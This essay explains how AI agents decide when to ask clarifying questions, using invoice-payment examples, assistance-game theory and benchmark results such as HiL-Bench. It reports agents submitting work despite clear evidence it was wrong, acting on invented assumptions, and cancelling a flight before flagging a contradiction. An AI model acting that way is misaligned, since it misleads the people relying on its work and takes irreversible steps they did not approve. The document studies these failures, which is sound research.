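Microsoft researchers built this reasoning into LookOut, a program from the 1990s that helped people make appointments from their email. LookOut used a message's wording to estimate the probability that the reader wanted to schedule something. As Horvitz explained in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), it then compared that probability with two thresholds. It did nothing if the probability was below the lower threshold, asked the reader if it was between the two, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment if it was above the higher one. The thresholds changed with the circumstances. For example, an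 unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should then require a higher probability before it acts.

The cost of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited before offering it. If interrupting the head of finance while she closes the monthly accounts costs €25, the agent does better to pay the invoice than to ask her then. Asking the next morning is better still, because the invoice isn't due for weeks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that all calculations of this kind predict that timing matters.

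### When the answer may be wrong

The agent can't count on a right answer from the head of finance, since even surgeons left out half the steps when describing their own procedures. Let q be the probability that she is right, whichever the practice is. Asking costs €5, and if the agent does as she says, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q. In 90% of these mistakes it wrongly holds the invoice, which costs €30, and in the other 10% it wrongly pays, which costs €200. The expected cost is therefore 5 + (1 − q)(0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 200) = 5 + 47(1 − q).

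| Chance that she is right (q) | Expected cost of asking and obeying |
|---|---|
| 100% | €5.00 |
| 80% | €14.40 |
| 68% | €20.04 |
| 60% | €23.80 |
| 50% | €28.50 |

Below about 68%, the agent does better to pay without asking.

An unreliable answer can still contain some information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a classic proof that free information never makes the expected result worse. The proof requires that the agent has the same choices before and after the answer, and that it weighs the answer correctly. At q = 60%, mistakes cost €18.80 on average if the agent obeys her and €20 if it simply pays. Her answer is therefore worth €1.20, but it costs €5. Below about 57%, the agent should pay even if she says "hold", so her answer is worth nothing.

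The formula also assumes that she is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If she recites the written procedure, which requires a purchase order, she will say "hold" every time. Obeying her then costs €5 for the question and an expected €27 for holding, which is more than if the agent had either paid or held the invoice without asking. However, she is the principal, so if she means "hold" as an instruction, the agent must hold the invoice whatever the clerks usually do. The agent should therefore make clear whether it is asking what the office does or what she wants it to do.

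### Better questions and cheaper mistakes

Each percentage point of reliability saves 47 cents here, so a better question is often worth the extra work. Asking "Do we pay invoices without a purchase order?" is likely to get her to repeat what the page says. The agent can instead show her the extinguisher firm's invoice beside two earlier ones without an order, one that the clerks paid and one that they held. If this raises q from 60% to 90%, but the extra reading time brings the cost of the question to €8, the expected cost falls from €23.80 to €12.70. Nobody has measured these figures for invoices, but an interviewer's prompts did help surgeons describe more steps of the emergency neck procedure. The agent could also ask the clerk who dealt with the last such invoice, if the head of finance is happy for the clerk to decide.

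People often find it easier to judge a draft than to answer a question. The agent can put the payment in Friday's batch with the note "no purchase order", and the clerks can cancel it before then. A wrong payment that a clerk notices in time costs perhaps €20 of work instead of €200. If the clerks notice four out of five, a wrong payment costs 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200 = €56 on average. With a 10% chance that this payment is wrong, the expected cost of putting it in the batch is €5.60. That is almost as good as asking someone who always knows, and much better than asking someone who is right 80% of the time. But if nobody reads the batch, the expected cost is €20 again.

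The agent may learn less from the correction than expected. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played the manager of a delivery service, a factory or a similar operation in 79 sessions. They knew facts that a planning agent lacked, and could reject its plans. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies didn't include the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same part omitted it from only 7% of its replies. A clerk may likewise cross the invoice off the list without saying why, and the agent should then ask her one specific question about it.

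### Agents that do the calculation

Real requests seldom come with two options and a percentage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that has a language model supply the missing parts:

1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It proposes a few questions and imagines how a user with each of those wishes would answer.
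3. After each imagined answer, it revises its guesses and estimates how good the best action would then be.
4. It asks the best question if the expected improvement is greater than the cost. Otherwise it acts.

In tests in a simulated kitchen, REVOIR had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't met. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions. Part of its success therefore came from knowing what people tend to want.

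In a separate test with ambiguous questions, some users could correct the system's answer afterwards. When they could, REVOIR with a small model relied on corrections and needed less help from the user in total, while the other methods needed more. All the users were simulated, so they were probably more forthcoming than Tang and colleagues' participants.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an agent takes the stakes into account. The agent had to guess an animal for one point or diagnose a disease for ten, and it lost the same small fraction of a point for every question. It asked more questions about the disease. Across a range of tasks and deductions, it matched or beat the best competing rule in 18 of 20 settings, even though the researchers had tuned the competing rules for each setting. When the deduction was very large, the agent scored −0.96,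 while one that never asked scored 0, probably because the agent overestimated how much its questions would help.

This calculation is only as good as its probabilities. The models' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well for animals but less well for diseases. An agent that is 98% sure about the extinguisher invoice when it should be 90% sure will pay without asking, because it will put the expected cost of paying at €4 when it is actually €20.

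### Facts that change the decision

An agent with several gaps in its knowledge also has to choose what to ask about. Tang and colleagues measured what each missing fact was worth in 43 planning tasks. They had software work out the safest plan for someone who doesn't know whether the fact is true, then calculated how far that plan could still fall short of the best one. In one task, two vehicles collect passengers. Knowing that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 matters a great deal, because the agent would otherwise give it too long a route. The best plan is the same whether or not vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, although that fact sounds just as important.

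The value of a fact can depend on what else the agent knows. The same service had an unwritten rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. The rule made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, because the best plan already complied with it. Once the agent learned about the day's other changes, it had to make a new plan, and the rule then mattered.

Four recent models had trouble telling facts that mattered from similar facts that didn't. Before submitting their first plan, three of them found out 39 to 52% of the first kind and 32 to 41% of the second. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions and learned almost nothing. On one set of large problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. The models were much better at planning than at asking. When they had all the facts from the start, 5 to 28% of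 their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58 to 98% when they had to ask for them.

Each answer changes which facts matter, so the agent should wait for it before choosing the next question. Researchers call this adaptive preference elicitation. Suppose the agent has learned that the office pays invoices without a purchase order up to some limit between €0 and €4,000. It could ask about an invoice of €2,000, then one of €1,000 or €3,000 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after three the agent knows the limit to within €500.

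This reduces the agent's uncertainty as fast as possible, but the office may not need that reduction. If nearly all the invoices that arrive without an order are for less than €700, the agent should ask about one for €700. If she says yes, it can stop there. The reduction in uncertainty is called information gain, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a reward in training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared it with the value of information by building a version of REVOIR that asked whatever would reduce its uncertainty most. With a small model, in conversations that ended with the system's answer, this version asked up to nine questions, but its answers were never as good as REVOIR's best, which took between five and six questions. Where users could correct the answer, this version's best result was slightly better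 than REVOIR's, but it needed about seven questions and corrections, compared with fewer than four for REVOIR.

### One answer for many invoices

The agent has so far counted only the benefit for a single invoice, but the extinguisher firm will send more. If the office gets 12 such invoices a year, paying them all without asking has an expected cost of 12 × €20 = €240. At q = 60%, asking once and applying the answer to all 12 has an expected cost of €5 + 12 × €18.80 = €230.60. Asking costs €5 and saves an expected €1.20 per invoice, so it pays off from the fifth invoice on. REVOIR would leave out these later savings, because it calculates only one step ahead within the present conversation.

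A wrong answer also applies to all 12 invoices. If the agent wrongly holds them, the supplier will complain and somebody will correct the rule. The supplier has no reason to complain about payments that should have been held, so the agent should show the clerks the first few payments it makes under a new rule. It should also ask which invoices the answer covers, since "Yes, pay them" may refer to this firm, to every firm that services equipment once a year, or to anything under €1,000. And it should record the date of the answer, because the head of finance may change her mind if the firm is sold.

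### Learning from what people do

The agent doesn't need to ask some of the questions if it can learn the answers by watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises them as it sees what she does. Nobody has to tell it to ask or to pay attention, because it can't score well without finding out what she wants.

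In the example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to choose this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best strategy for both of them, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

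People who know that someone is learning from them have a reason to behave differently. The senior clerk might send back a €15 invoice that she would normally pay, to teach the agent that orders matter. If the agent takes this for her usual habit, it will hold far too many invoices. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot learns from an action depends on how it thinks the human would have acted in every other case. If it is wrong about that, it will draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate observation.

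Assistance games also assume that the human knows what she wants, even if she can't say it, which fits the senior clerk. Many versions assume that she usually chooses what is best for her but sometimes slips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how many slips a robot expected in a navigation task, and it did best when it expected some. When it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. When it expected no slips, it couldn't distinguish between wishes that led to the same route. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games, which doesn't require the human to be rational. The robot still needs some model of how people respond, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) warns that the models in earlier work can differ a lot from how real people behave.

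The basic game has one human, whereas the invoice office has three clerks and a head of finance. The agent can learn from the clerks how they handle spare parts, but it would also learn to split invoices.

### Reading wishes from how people left things

The agent may have arrived too late to watch people work, but Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that it can still learn from what they have left behind. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is unbroken, although she has been walking about the room for some time. If she didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot concludes that she does mind and goes round it.

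Their algorithm considers different wishes Alice might have. For each, it adds up the probabilities of everything she could have done that would have left the room as the robot found it. It then chooses the wishes that make this room most likely. The robot learns nothing from something that would look the same whatever she did, such as a carpet that doesn't show footprints. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the opposite example, a carpet that does show them. If it is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

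In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase and also began to pick apples after finding two in a basket. When the vase stood in a corner that Alice had no reason to visit, the fact that it was unbroken gave no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked straight over it. The method assumes that Alice mostly acts sensibly, and the robot had to know in advance what every action does and which features of the room might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced some of this prior knowledge with learned models, and taught a simulated robot a skill from a single snapshot of someone performing it.

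In the invoice office, the agent might check the delivery notes for eight paid invoices that had no purchase order and find the warehouse foreman's initials on all of them. If the clerks insist on his initials before they pay, the agent would expect to find them on all eight. If the clerks don't care and he initials half of all notes anyway, the chance of finding them on all eight is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, so this result is about 256 times more likely if the clerks insist. But if he initials every note, the initials are no evidence that the clerks require them, so the agent should also check the notes for invoices that had purchase orders.

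If no foreign supplier has ever sent an invoice without an order, the files can't show what the clerks would do with one. The pairs of invoices just under €5,000 are evidence of what the clerks wanted, but not of what the head of finance wants. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the wishes a robot infers conflict with its instructions, it could tell the person it works for about the conflict and ask her what to do.

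### When the principal hasn't decided yet

All these methods assume that the principal already wants something definite. In *The Construction of Preference*, which they edited, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for it. Much of their evidence comes from preference reversals. When choosing between two bets, many people take a good chance of a small win over a small chance of a big one, but when pricing each bet, they put the higher price on the second. If they had a settled preference, choosing and pricing would put the bets in the same order. In an earlier article with the same title, Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the method used to elicit them.

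People can give different answers to the same question at different times. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked the same people ten times in two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. They warn that training an AI tool on unstable answers can lead it away from what people want.

If the agent asks the head of finance "Shall I risk €640 on an invoice nobody ordered?", she may well say no. She may also say no if it asks "Shall I keep the extinguisher firm waiting over a missing form?", though that answer would mean paying the invoice and the first would mean holding it. Either answer alone would look like a clear instruction, but the agent would have decided the outcome by how it worded the question.

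One reply is that constructing a preference is fine if people do it well. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, concludes that the process of asking matters, and mentions group deliberation such as a jury's. By this argument, the agent should give the head of finance what she needs to make up her mind, including what each mistake would cost and what the clerks have done so far. She then sets the rule by answering, rather than recalling one that already existed. The q in the calculation, which measured the chance that she remembers correctly, is now closer to the chance that she will still agree with her answer next month.

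Lichtenstein and Slovic claim that people often construct their preferences, which leaves room for settled ones. The head of finance, for example, is sure she doesn't want to pay for work that nobody did. The agent can check a less obvious preference by asking her about the same invoice in two ways, a few days apart. If her answers agree, it can go ahead. If they don't, it should show her both and ask her to decide. Checking this way takes more of her time than asking once, so it makes sense for a rule that will cover many invoices but not for a single one.

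### A practice missing from the list

The agent in the example considered only paying and holding, but the clerks may do neither at first. They might phone the warehouse to check that someone has serviced the extinguishers, ask the foreman to write a purchase order after the fact, and then pay. If the agent asks "Pay or hold?", the head of finance will say "Pay", which is correct but leaves out the earlier steps. The agent will pay without the phone call or the order, and will later do the same with an invoice for a service visit that never took place.

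The calculation can't show that an option is missing from the agent's list, because it divides 100% of the probability among the options already there. The proof that free information can't hurt doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the agent's probabilities describe the answers it will get. Dong and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of actions and questions, so it never faced a missing option. In an office, the agent writes its own list, and it is most likely to leave out whatever is peculiar to that office.

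The agent can allow for practices it hasn't thought of by reserving some probability for them. Suppose that, judging by the practices it knows, it is 99% sure it should pay rather than hold the invoice. Paying then has an expected cost of €2, less than the €5 cost of asking. By the 3/T estimate for unrecorded factors, 60 invoices in a row without a new factor still leave up to a 5% chance that the next will involve one. If the agent reserves that 5% and assumes that paying in such a case would cost as much as any other wrong payment, the chance that paying is right falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The expected cost of paying rises to €11.90, so the agent should ask. After 400 invoices without a new factor, the same calculation gives about €3.50, so it can pay.

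The question has to be open enough for the clerk to mention something the agent didn't know to ask about. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, "Any other constraints?" gets no useful answer, but only because the rules limit the person to answering questions about specific things. A real clerk may not answer it much better. But if the agent asks her what she did with the extinguisher firm's invoice last year, starting from when she opened it, she will probably mention the phone call.

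## HiL-Bench: measuring whether agents ask at the right time

An agent must notice that something is missing before it can judge whether a question is worth asking. In April 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, published a benchmark of this ability in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 300 tasks that good models could already do, hid some of the facts the models needed, and recorded whether the models asked.

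Half the tasks are changes to real software projects. The other half are questions about a database, which the agent answers by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Experts rewrote each task to contain three to five blockers, gaps that prevent the agent from doing the task correctly unless it asks. There are 1,131 blockers, of three kinds:

- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick one is.
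- Ambiguous requests (36%). "Countries in the Middle East" can mean several different lists.
- Contradictions (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California and then names schools in the south.

The agent usually discovers a blocker only while working. For example, it may open a table and find seven similar rating columns, with no indication of which is the "overall" rating. It can then ask a simulated colleague. A language model compares the question with a list of the task's blockers and returns the exact answer if the question matches one. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one.

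Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking questions and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers. A failure should therefore reflect poor judgement about asking rather than poor programming. This works better for the database tasks than for the software tasks, where three of the four models they first tested passed only 67 to 69% even when given every answer.

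### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, but its colleague would soon stop replying. The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, therefore combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that hit a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it asked about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

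Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 44%. An agent that found the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

Ask-F1 can still be higher for the less useful agent. In a task with four blockers, an agent that asks two questions and hits a blocker each time has 100% precision and 50% recall, for a score of 67%. Another agent finds all four with ten questions and scores 57%. But the first agent can't do the task correctly without the two answers it is missing. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report Pass@3, the share of tasks for which at least one of three attempts gives a correct result.

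Neither measure includes the cost of a question or a mistake, so neither shows whether those ten questions were worth asking. For the fire extinguisher invoice, a wrong payment cost as much as forty questions, so ten questions would have been worth asking if they prevented one wrong payment.

### What agents missed in the spring

In the first tests, pass rates collapsed when the agents had to ask for the missing facts:

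| Model | Database, with all the facts | Database, had to ask | Software, with all the facts | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is so steep partly because an agent needs every answer to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in 0.61⁴, or 14%, of attempts and succeed at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual 39.3%.

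The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked the least, between one and two questions per task, and found at most 27% of the blockers. They usually started from a wrong assumption and carried on confidently. According to the documentation for one database task, a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to look for "stable economic conditions". In another task, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind.

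Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them addressed a blocker. Without the colleague, it often explored the database but never ran the query it needed. Access to the colleague usually got it to run one, though the query was often wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at asking questions on database tasks. On software tasks, it asked nearly five questions per task, and only 26% of them were on target. It also tended to notice a problem and do nothing about it. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of the failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong. It had nobody to ask in those runs, so submitting may have been all it could do. When it could ask, the figure was still 40%, though that is only 8 of 20 cases.

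Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents overlook gaps in software tasks because they know so much about how programmers usually work that they fill the gaps with common practice, and that gaps are easier to notice in a database full of one organisation's own definitions. Claude and Gemini did find far more of the database blockers, but the GPT models found slightly more of the software ones, which doesn't fit this explanation.

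Training can change these habits. Scale AI reports that a smaller model's Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks after training.

### Asking before the work begins

Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent could ask all its questions at the start and then work undisturbed, as a manager might prefer. On the database tasks, they let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task description and question the colleague, but not look at the database. The share of blockers it found fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both halves often appear in the task description.

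The size of the drop partly reflects the benchmark's design, because the experts placed blockers where an agent would find them only by working. But some problems with invoices also appear only during the work. Before it opens the mailbox on Monday morning, the agent has no reason to ask about a bill from the fire extinguisher firm that lacks a purchase order. It would do better to work through a week's invoices as drafts, collect its questions, and take them to the head of finance together, except that a question affecting every later step is worth asking immediately.

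### The ranking in December 2026

The results above are already old. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the page on which the company's research arm ranks new models, had these scores on 5 December 2026, among others:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 |
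| GPT-5.5 | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |

The scores in the ranking are unlabeled, but they are almost certainly pass rates. Most correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), and their margins of error are the right size for a proportion of 300 tasks. Ask-F1 scores would match those values only by coincidence.

The best score is now about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, so the conclusion from the spring that no leading model reliably asks at the right time is out of date. The text on the same page still describes the spring results, when Opus 4.6 was first with 24%. Scale Labs doesn't explain why the same model scores 38.33 in the ranking, so comparing a score in the ranking with one in the paper isn't a reliable way to measure progress.

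Other developers caught up quickly. On 22 October, Scale Labs ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first, almost 13 points ahead of the second model. Six weeks later, two new models were within four points of it, less than the margin of error. Newer models don't always score higher, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5.

A high pass rate doesn't show that a model asks good questions, because a model that asks fifty questions and one that asks four can both pass. In the spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 each passed about a fifth of the tasks, but their Ask-F1 scores were 43% and 30%. A firm considering one of the leading models should find out how many questions it asks, especially if the same head of finance will have to answer them all.

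### When a question is unnecessary

An agent can fill the gaps in HiL-Bench only by asking. In ordinary work, it can fill many gaps itself, and it should do so without interrupting people. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) included both kinds of gap in *LHAW*, an earlier study from Scale AI. They deleted one or two details, such as a deadline or a file name, from complete instructions, then ran agents on the incomplete versions to see whether the deletions mattered. In some of the 285 resulting tasks, the agents always failed without the missing details, and in others they reliably worked them out.

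On one set of tasks that required combining many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every task when the instructions were complete and 47% when they were incomplete. When it could ask a simulated user about the incomplete instructions, it passed 78%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question.

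GPT-5.2's readiness to ask in LHAW is surprising, because its successors asked the least in HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues describe each model family's failures as a stable fingerprint, but the GPT family's may have changed between versions. Or GPT models may ask readily when the gap is visible in their instructions, as in LHAW, but miss gaps that appear later.

Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a failure. It also completed less of the work with the executive. Asking raised its average progress by 16.7 points, compared with 25.6 with the waiting user. So a single sentence about the user's time can change how often an agent asks, but the agent still has to guess which questions to drop.

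Vague wording sometimes did more harm than leaving a detail out. When the instructions mentioned "the file" without naming it, agents often chose one confidently, whereas leaving out any mention of it could prompt them to ask. "As we usually do" is vague in the same way, because it sounds like an instruction without specifying what to do.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent that always stopped to ask would do no harm, but it would be useless. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, the researchers changed one thing, such as removing a necessary detail or making two records disagree, so that the agent should ask or refuse. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

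The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should stop. Later models may do better, since the test included none released after the spring. The test counts asking and refusing as equally good, so it can't show whether an agent that stopped would have asked a useful question.

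Stopping too late can be worse than not stopping. In one task, a traveller wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted one another. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. The models were also no more careful when a mistake would affect the outside world than when they only had to write a report, although a report is much easier to correct than a cancelled flight.

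### When nobody mentions asking

HiL-Bench tells agents that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve. Most people don't say this when they give an agent a task. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues examined what agents do without such a reminder. They removed the scope, the technical terms or the user's preferences from questions and gave them to three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They then sorted the replies by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing a gap.

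Most replies showed no sign of noticing. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked in 13 to 18% of runs, depending on the question set, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%. The reports answered the original questions much less well. On one question set, the average score of the agent DR Tulu fell from 0.79 to 0.29 out of 1.

The sources cited in the reports still supported the claims about as often as before, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the operation from the question, the agent wrote mostly about people who cough up blood. An agent in the invoice office could similarly produce a well-documented payment list based on a wrong idea of what the office usually does.

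Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mostly notice the worst gaps, which are also the hardest to guess. An assumption at the top of a draft is still useful if somebody reads it and can correct it before the agent spends an hour on the rest.

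### How often Claude Code stops to ask

All these tests use artificial gaps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at about 500,000 real sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped more often than people interrupted it.

The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to get test results or other diagnostic information. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before taking an action. So the questions that HiL-Bench tests account for a fairly small share of stops.

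These figures show that Claude Code asks more when the work is harder, but not that it asks about the right things. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures also can't include questions it should have asked but didn't. In 32% of interruptions, the reason people gave was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude Code, and a question might have prevented some of these. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns and newer users in about 5%, perhaps partly because experienced users are quicker to see what the agent lacks.

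A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those on how to do it. The study doesn't report how often Claude Code asked questions. Sessions succeeded more often when the user seemed to know the subject well, though this is partly a result of the measurement, since the study judged expertise by things like how precisely people gave directions. Even so, it suggests that coding agents work best for people who can say what they want, which the head of finance can't do for much of the work in her office.

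### One exact answer

HiL-Bench is reliable because its rules for blockers are strict. The experts rejected any blocker that lacked a single exact answer, such as a number or a format, or whose answer an agent could guess or find in the files. The simulated colleague has all the answers, is always available, and is meant to give the exact answer whenever an agent asks about a blocker. In the extinguisher calculation, this corresponds to a practically 100% chance of a right answer.

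Some gaps in the invoice office would meet these rules. If an invoice belongs to one of two project accounts and nothing in the files shows which, somebody can name the account and the agent can continue. The haulage company's early payments would not qualify, because the agent could find them in the accounts, and HiL-Bench gives no credit for finding an answer in old records. The repair bills would also be hard to include, since each of the three clerks knows only part of the answer.

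The senior clerk's judgement of doubtful invoices doesn't meet the first rule. To turn it into a blocker, an expert would have to write down exactly what makes an invoice doubtful, which the clerk herself can't do. Scale AI argues that agents will always need to ask because some context stays "locked in someone's head". That is a good reason to ask for a threshold that nobody wrote down, but people can only tell an agent what they are able to put into words.

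People may not be able to say what they want at the start, even if they can later. To make their own incomplete questions realistic, Wen and colleagues studied 203 cases in which three junior researchers had rewritten a question after reading an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information missing from the first. The researchers probably already knew some of this information but didn't realise that the agent needed it. In other cases, they may have worked out what they wanted only by reading an answer that missed the point, so asking them beforehand would have been too early.

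An agent that passes 80% of HiL-Bench is probably very good at finding out which project account to use. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent can learn from the invoices the senior clerk has stopped to predict which one she would stop next.

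## Training agents to judge when to ask

Agents ask too few questions partly because ordinary training gives them no reason to ask. A typical training task for a coding agent has a complete description and an automatic check of the result. Nobody is there to answer a question, so asking only wastes a step. If a detail is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly gets the same reward as one that found it out. Trinh and colleagues add that training on people's preferences doesn't penalise a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. Raters usually compare single replies. A rater who sees "Which project account do you mean?" next to "Done, I've paid it" will probably prefer the second, unless she knows the money came from the wrong account.

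Having a language model rate the questions doesn't solve this. Deng and colleagues used shop tasks to train a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer service agent. When a language model rated the quality of the questions during training, the agent later completed 18.3% of new shop tasks, up from 16.5% without the questions, but its success rate on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%. When the small model was instead rewarded for how much each exchange revealed about the customer's goal, the agent completed 18.3% of the shop tasks and 17.3% of the airline tasks.

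Researchers had proposed other remedies earlier. In 2024 Andukuri and colleagues introduced STaR-GATE, which has a model hold practice conversations and trains it on the ones that ended well. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the later turns of a conversation and based preferences between replies on where each would lead. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, point out that STaR-GATE doesn't identify which question in a successful conversation helped, and that the simulated turns produce only a yes-or-no signal.

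### A reward for each useful question

Trinh and colleagues used their benchmark, HiL-Bench, to train the open model Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. They trained one copy on database tasks and another on software tasks, each with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that didn't or that repeated an earlier one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

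In a task with four blockers, the rewards work out as follows:

| Questions | Hits | Reward for hits | Penalty for misses | Share found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Trinh and colleagues say that this reward preserves the aim of Ask-F1. Unlike Ask-F1, though, it scores ten questions that find all four blockers higher than two questions that each find a different one, which is an improvement.

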